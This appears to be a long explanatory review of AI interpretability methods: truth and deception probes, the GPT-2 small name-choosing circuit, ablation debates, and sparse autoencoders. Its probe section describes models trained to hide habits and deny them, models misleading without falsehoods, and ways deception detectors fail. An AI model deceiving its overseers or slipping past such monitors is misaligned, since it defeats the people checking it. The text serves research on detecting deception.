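Amodei's worry about asking a model whether it deceives people explains the appeal of a lie detector that reads the model's activations instead. In early attempts, researchers ran a model on true statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and false ones, such as "Rome is the name of a country", and trained a probe on the activations to tell the two apart.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one of these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b. When they trained it on other topics and tested it on scientific facts, it was about 83 percent accurate at the last layer. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53 percent. The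 probe had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann expected more varied training data to help but doubted that it could solve the problem. Researchers can only train a probe on statements they can label with confidence, and the true ones tend to also be commonly believed, easy to verify and present in textbooks. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would get the same score on these statements as a probe for truth, but would differ from it on the disputed or unknown cases for which people want a lie detector.

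Another method, by Burns and colleagues (2022), avoids labels. It trains a probe p on pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ by minimising

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their version usually met both conditions by detecting which sentence contained the negation. Its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the minimum. Burns and colleagues had reported over 80 percent on many of their own datasets, so hiding the negation better might make the method work. However, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would meet the conditions just as well as one that detects "true".

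Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that a probe can extract correct answers that play no role in what the model does. They give the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. That person can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts or invest according to them. Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board showed that the model uses it, but a truth probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

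### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, aimed to detect deception more broadly, not only false statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes their training method. For one probe, they placed the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They collected activations at each token of the fact except the last five, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions. For another, they used short role-plays in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Since all the facts in the first dataset were true, the first probe, strictly speaking, learned to recognise an instruction to be dishonest. Whether this carries over to actual deception is an open question.

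The usual score for these probes is AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive answer gets a higher deception score than a random honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 0.964 for a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. The new probes in that paper were close to perfect on data like their training data, but scored at most 0.706 on the same scenarios. On another unfamiliar dataset, their top score was 0.992. In that dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples had different instructions but identical answers, whereas in the role-plays a probe had to detect deception from the answer itself. The older probe may have done better partly because it was used on a larger model.

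In their own tests, von Klinski and colleagues had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, who give false answers to factual questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the two probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.862 and 0.941 at separating these answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones. But each character's answers came with a different prompt from the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt. When the true answers followed the character's prompt as well, the probe trained on instructions fell to 0.438 and the one trained on role-plays to 0.819. (All four scores are averages over 15 characters.)

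The deception probes can be defended here, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not train them to meet von Klinski and colleagues' definition of a lie. Under that definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it calls the earth flat, because it contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant and the user reads the same falsehood either way. The definition is reasonable for safety purposes, but staying in character is not obviously deception.

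This defence does not help with another test, in which the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. The same two probes scored 0.170 and 0.393, so they tended to rate the correct sum as more deceptive. Nearly all the other earlier probes in the study also scored below 0.5, and the one exception gave reversed results on other tests. The probes seem to have partly learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in models trained to be honest. Levinstein and Herrmann had warned about this kind of correlate.

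Better training data removes some of these faults. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the instructions require a false answer, and the resulting linear probe scored 0.976 on the characters with a shared prompt. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, which is less impressive because they designed the training data to remove that confusion. They expect other correlates to be found. On another model, Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests but only 0.171 on the characters.

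Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise attributes probes' failures under changes of writing style to narrow training data. After training on more varied styles, the probes averaged about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also reports success at detecting sabotage and deception that models do not put into words. These results suggest that probes can improve a lot, but each covers only the kinds of variation the researchers thought to test. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, so even a perfect truth probe might miss some deception.

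The deeper difficulty is checking whether a deception probe is right. Researchers can check a probe of an Othello board because the rules determine the correct board after every move. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception by AI systems that they can label with similar confidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to train models to have hidden habits, such as inventing academic citations. These models mention the habit in the reasoning they write before answering but deny it when asked, which gives researchers better grounds for labelling the denial a lie. However, the models were not trained to fool the detectors, and the paper calls such training an important next step.

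## A circuit for choosing the right name

A probe can find information in a model's activations, but it does not explain how the model produced that information. Researchers look for circuits to explain this. The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

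The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small uses a similar procedure, carried out by 26 of its attention heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measured success with the logit difference. A logit is the score the model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the difference is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). The test used 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name scored higher in 99.3 percent of sentences, but its average probability was only 49 percent because other words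 could follow too. The logit difference ignores those words, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

### What the 26 heads do

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they sent one head's activation from the copy along a single route in the normal run. A sharp fall in the logit difference showed that the route mattered.

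Three heads near the end of the model had the largest positive effect on the output. At the last word, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name and copied it to the output, so the team called them name mover heads. To check whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

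The name movers prefer "Mary" because four S-inhibition heads in earlier layers reduce the name movers' attention to "John" (S stands for the subject, John). The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", where still earlier heads have recorded that the name is a repeat. Some of these earlier heads, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Others, the induction heads, rely on previous token heads, which record at "went" that the word before it was "John". An induction head at the second "John" can then find this record. The resulting signal carries both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect.

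Two more groups of heads are not part of the simple algorithm. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name mover heads take over if the regular ones are missing. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They suspect this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

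The circuit contains only attention heads, and the MLP blocks kept running in all of these experiments. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible, so the account leaves out part of the computation.

### Three criteria

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's average output over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is that of the circuit alone.

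Their first criterion, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13 percent of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. This criterion is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness because it compares only outputs.

A circuit can score well on it and still miss half the mechanism. Suppose a model solves a task in two parallel ways, either of which is enough. A circuit containing just one of them would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that circuit and model stay similar when the same heads K are missing from both:

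|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K in C.

The 26 heads allow about 67 million possible sets K, so the team could only try some. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. However, when the team searched for the worst case, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit failed this criterion.

Minimality requires that removing any head in the circuit changes the result, at least after some others have been removed. Each did so by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

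A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, but it did worse when the team removed random heads or whole groups of heads. The team could not have determined which circuit was the better account from faithfulness alone.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When they repeated "John" a third time instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. The result supports the general algorithm more than the list of 26 heads, and the team acknowledges that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

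### Swapping values between runs

Ablating a head does not reveal what it computes. A stricter test is to treat the explanation as an algorithm with intermediate values and check whether the network's activations behave like those values. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues developed much of this approach from 2020 on.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first computes a + b, stores the result in a certain activation, and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), the activation should hold 9. An interchange intervention copies that activation from the second run into the first, and the output should then become 9 + 3 = 12.

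An output of 12 would also be consistent with the activation holding b + c, because copying it would then give 1 + 11. Taking the activation from (4, 5, 10) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the output should still be 12 if the activation holds a + b, but 16 if it holds b + c. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of interventions after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. An IIA of 100 percent means that the outputs matched after every intervention they tried, but those may be a small fraction of all possible interventions.

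Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead makes changes that should leave the behaviour the same. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, researchers replace activations with ones from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. In the toy network, the input (0, 3, 8) also has a + b = 3, so copying its activation into the run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6. The strict version follows every path through the model separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical.

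In a real network, a value like a + b may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a value by training a direction in activation space until swapping the activations along it changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

### The score depends on the ablation

The 87 percent comes from one way of disabling the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the same circuit and changed only how they disabled the rest. They scored the circuit as 100 × F(C)/F(M), where F measures how strongly the circuit (C) or the full model (M) favours the right name over the wrong one. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong name.

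Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. One can also ablate single connections, so that a head's real output reaches some later components but not others. This matches the circuit better, because Wang and colleagues specified which connections belong to it. With this change, the median score rose to well over 100 percent. Scores were lower when the ablation used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, or when it was applied at every word instead of only where the circuit's definition requires it. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

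Scores also varied widely between sentences, even with the method fixed. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not for many individual sentences. For anyone relying on the explanation for a particular input, those failures matter more than the average.

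Part of the disagreement arises because different ablations test different things. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the components that determine this. Replacing them with averages keeps this information.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each point in a text, the model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Swapping in an activation from another text therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, even though setting it to zero breaks the program. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to fail on this model, but the answer key was based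 on setting activations to zero, while the methods swapped activations or approximated this. When the researchers used a matching answer key and ablated single connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

They write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". On this view, a faithfulness score is informative only with an exact description of the ablation.

### Dormant pathways

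Swapping activations along a trained direction has a different weakness. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

x → (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) → 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. On x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap worked only because it used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, a pathway that the network never normally uses, but the result makes it look as though this direction stored the input.

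Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the signal that encodes whether the right name comes first or second. They searched an MLP block that had seemed unimportant to Wang and colleagues and, separately, the residual stream after the same layer. The table gives the percentage of the logit difference that each swap removed. At 100 percent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit.

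| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected part is the part that cannot affect the MLP block's output or, for the residual stream, where the three name mover heads attend. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

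After Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers, DAS found an even more effective direction in the block, so the method fails a random baseline there. They also changed facts this way, for instance making a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why researchers could edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, h₃ is obviously the right answer, but it overlaps with some combinations of h₂ and h₃ that cancel out at the output. Removing this overlap and repeating the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ fails the test too.

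Wu and colleagues also reject the evidence from GPT-2 small. Swapping along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components may each contribute part of a signal. Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can be misleading. If the swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still chooses the same name. They see dormant pathways as facts about how networks represent information and reject the word "illusion".

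The two groups agree on most of the facts about this circuit. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the MLP block again had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 4 percent and the residual stream about 70 percent, so both groups place the signal in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the roles of the directions in their toy network depend partly on how one describes the network. Despite these objections, they are right to warn that a swap can change the output as predicted without revealing how the model normally works. In GPT-2 small, swapping the whole MLP activation exposed this problem without the disputed subtraction.

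### Thousands of explanations for one network

An explanation can score perfectly without being the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this the problem of identifiability, which is whether only one explanation fits the evidence or several incompatible ones fit it equally well. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same answer but produce different intermediate values.

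The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might implement them. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways, all with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. The two approaches together produced roughly 45,700 explanations, most of which contradict each other.

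Other networks gave similar results, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should show why. Two peer-reviewed studies have already given contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third study found both partly right but not directly comparable, because their methods differed.

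One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable if the goal is to steer the model, but it is less helpful for finding out whether Ana's postcode caused her rejection, because the postcode might be a cause in one explanation and not in another that fits equally well.

The problem gets worse with more complicated ways of matching an algorithm to a network. DAS normally looks only for directions, which is a strong restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then identify the input from the activation and compute whatever value the algorithm needs, much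 as Hewitt and Liang's non-linear probe memorised nonsense labels.

Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100 percent on the Mary and John task with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the mapping. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity required may indicate something about what a model has learned. Searching only for directions avoids the trivial matches, but there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways, which such a search would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

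This result does not directly affect the circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues intervened on whole heads and did not train a mapping.

### What remains of the circuit

The signal about the position of the repeated name is the best-supported part of the original account, because several methods found it and are unlikely to have all produced the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues traced it with path patching. Makelov and colleagues found a direction for it by training on the model's outputs alone. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, and it is similar to the one that most affects where the name movers attend (a cosine similarity of 0.78, where unrelated directions would score about 0.03). Wu and colleagues found the signal in the same layer.

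The claim that each head has a distinct role is less secure. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the two S-inhibition heads in this layer mattered most for the position signal, but together they gave an IIA of less than 20 percent. The signal only became clear when they considered many heads at once. This result and the failed completeness test suggest that the 26 heads are a good outline of the main route but not a full account of how the model chooses a name.

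The account also covers a narrow set of sentences in a small model. Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at GPT-2 medium found more complex behaviour. To study a much larger commercial model, researchers later traced circuits through a replacement model, a more readable network trained to imitate parts of the original.

Automatically discovered circuits can be sensitive to the wording of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that one popular method returns markedly different circuits for paraphrased prompts, and proposes a way to guarantee stability under limited changes to the data. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method kept 5 percent of GPT-2's connections for the Mary and John task. The circuit it found on ordinary sentences scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three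 people. Because the first score is already poor, this is mainly evidence against that method at that circuit size, not against the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand.

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods on the same tasks. Its results support using attribution methods, which estimate the importance of components from gradients instead of ablating them one at a time. The results also cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders help locate variables that researchers already know about. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour, and components outside it may handle unusual cases.

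A common benchmark makes scores easier to compare, but the wrong circuit can still score higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and found that the worse circuit sometimes had the higher faithfulness score. For one method tested with zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit in these misranked pairs performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new examples.

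Newer work therefore adds other checks. *MechRL* (2026) tests whether removing a circuit destroys the behaviour, whether a random circuit of the same size does worse, and whether the new circuit contains previously found components. The random circuit is a useful baseline. The comparison with earlier findings has the weakness Miller and colleagues pointed out, because the earlier researchers may have used a different ablation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds estimates of statistical uncertainty, which matter when a program scans many candidates and keeps the best. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for provable guarantees, which most discovery methods lack. Some researchers also want papers to disclose the assumptions that rule out rival explanations.

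The circuit's fame has made it harder to use as a test for AI agents that do interpretability research. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 could describe the main heads and their roles when asked. The model credited the work to Anthropic, although most of the team was at Redwood Research. An agent built on such a model might reproduce the circuit from memory without examining GPT-2 small.

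## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Probes and circuit searches both start from something the researcher already has in mind. Ana's bank could test whether its model infers an applicant's age only because someone thought of age. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. People then try to work out what each feature stands for. For several years, SAEs were the field's main hope for breaking activations into readable parts, which Olah had called arguably the central task.

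### More features than dimensions

SAEs rest on the idea of superposition, which is easiest to see in a space of two dimensions that has to hold three features. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the activation by the feature's direction, component by component, adds the results and discards negative totals. If only a is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only a remains. If a and b occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network finds the right two features, but at half strength. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, describes the arrangement as a small network simulating a larger one.

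Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without it. In a layer with two neurons, for example, features in the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) are at right angles and do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is therefore weak evidence that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

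### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list z is the sparse code, because nearly all its entries should be zero for any one input. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, usually of length one, and these directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

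L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z, as *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) does for a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity.

This formula does not reward a feature for being readable or for being one the model uses. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford writes that researchers ask for sparse codes because they think these will be easier to interpret, and he questions how faithful the codes are.

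When a and b, two of the three directions above, occur together, a dictionary with the true directions rebuilds the activation as 1·a + 1·b, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary could include a fourth direction, d = (0.5, 0.87), which rebuilds the same activation perfectly with a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favours adding d, although the network that produced the activation has no separate concept in that direction.

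A related fault occurs in real SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that fired on words beginning with S but not on "short". Another feature already stood for "short", and because training penalizes activating more features, the SAE put the first-letter information into that one instead of activating both.

The reconstruction also leaves out information that the model uses. In OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

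### From DNA sequences to the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, reports that they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

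A rater scored features and neurons from 0 to 14 on how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The test was fairly demanding because the rater saw examples of weak as well as strong firing.

A year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest SAE had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and together these explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Although the SAE was trained only on text, one feature fired on photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge as well as on mentions of it in several languages, which a detector for the English words would not do.

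The team then fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was software and had none. In the best-known result, reproduced in Jorion (2024), it instead described itself as the bridge, with its orange colour and its towers. The public could talk to a version of this model, Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*).

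The demonstration is better evidence than a list of matching passages, because a label predicted the effect of an intervention. But it set the feature far above its ordinary strength and tested only one feature out of millions. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which makes Amodei's figure of 30 million features less impressive. *Scaling Monosemanticity* described its work on features that seemed related to deception or dangerous knowledge as very preliminary.

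### Where labels fail

Researchers usually start labeling a feature by collecting its top-activating examples, the passages in a large body of text that activate it most strongly. A person or a language model then writes down what those passages have in common.

Suppose the bank trains an SAE and finds a feature that someone labels "old age" because the 20 passages that activate it most strongly are all about retirement. The feature activates on 50,000 tokens, so the label is based on 0.04 percent of them, and many of the others occur in phrases such as "final payment" or "end of contract". When the feature activates on Ana's application, the loan officer concludes that the model has used her age, but the feature may have responded to the end date of her last job.

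The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses a well-known feature from the one-layer model that was labeled "God". Such a feature might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Templeton and colleagues found that passages matched a feature's label less well when the feature fired more weakly. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the same unit in BERT could seem to stand for different concepts depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

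Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points. Only about 30 percent of the features recurred. The others may still be useful descriptions, but their dependence on the starting point makes it hard to argue that they are the model's own units. This is the identifiability problem that Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks.

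### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

SAE features can be checked the way Adebayo and colleagues checked heatmaps, by scrambling the network and seeing what stays the same. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. One language model wrote a label for each feature from example passages. Another then used only the label to decide whether the highlighted words in new passages were the ones where the feature fired.

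In many settings, the scores and measures of reconstruction were similar for random and trained transformers. There are plausible reasons why a network that has learned nothing would contain readable features. Text is full of sparse, recurring patterns, and a random network preserves much of that structure because it turns the same word into similar activations each time. The network may also add superposition. An SAE can then find a feature for, say, the word "river", and the label "the word river" will predict its activations very well.

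The result shows that an SAE can get a high average label score without finding anything the model learned, and Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random baseline. It does not show that SAEs find nothing in a trained model, because features from random networks were more closely tied to single tokens, while trained networks also had more abstract ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE and keeps the trained model. One baseline freezes the dictionary directions at random values while the encoder learns. Another freezes the encoder, and a third lets the directions move only slightly from their random starting values. The table compares the baselines' scores with those of fully trained SAEs.

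| Test | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting where a feature fires from its label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

When each detector could use five features, the gap was between 3 and 8 percent. Training the dictionary therefore helps a little, but most of the score does not depend on it. The baselines are only partly random, since their trainable part can make up for much of the frozen part. They show that a good score does not establish that the directions are the model's own.

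The same paper includes a test on artificial data built from known features, in which SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the features. SAEs may do better on real activations, but nobody knows the true features there, so the same test can't be run.

### Simple methods did better

Some researchers do not need a dictionary to be the true one as long as it is useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionaries are useful in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks looked different from the training examples.

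An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that could use only one SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of requests but distinctly worse on the jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the jailbreaks than the probe on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information. After these results, the team gave research on SAEs a lower priority.

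*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on over 100 datasets, which provides stronger evidence than one unfavourable task. It concentrated on conditions in which a good dictionary should help, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels, but even there SAEs had no consistent advantage.

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford benchmark, tests steering as well as detection. It takes 500 concepts for each setting from feature labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, so the choice of concepts should if anything favour SAEs. For detection, each method must distinguish text that contains a concept from text that does not. The SAE features had an average AUROC of 0.70. The difference in means, which is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it, scored 0.94.

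To test steering, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, still followed the instruction and read fluently. Scores averaged 0.17 for steering with SAE features, 0.24 for steering with the difference in means, and 0.89 for asking the model to include the concept.

The poor detection result seems partly due to the feature labels rather than the features themselves. When the researchers ignored those labels and picked whichever feature best separated labelled examples, the SAE score rose to 0.92. But this approach needs the same labelled examples as the simple method and still does not outperform it. For steering, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that many features respond to a concept but do little to produce it. Leaving those features out improved the results by a factor of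 two to three, enough to compete with some methods that learn from labelled examples.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best defence of SAEs is that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs are for people who do not yet know what to look for. Someone who can already name a concept can collect examples of it and train a probe, and there is no reason to expect an SAE's general dictionary of features to do better.

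In DeepMind's experiment, the features that the sparse probes selected led the team to accidental patterns in its data, which it then removed. The ordinary probes benefited from this cleaning, so their better results may be partly due to the sparse autoencoder.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a similar use in safety work. Researchers find a conversation where a model behaves worryingly, look at which features were active, and follow up on those that suggest something more general, such as distress or awareness of being tested. This is difficult because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

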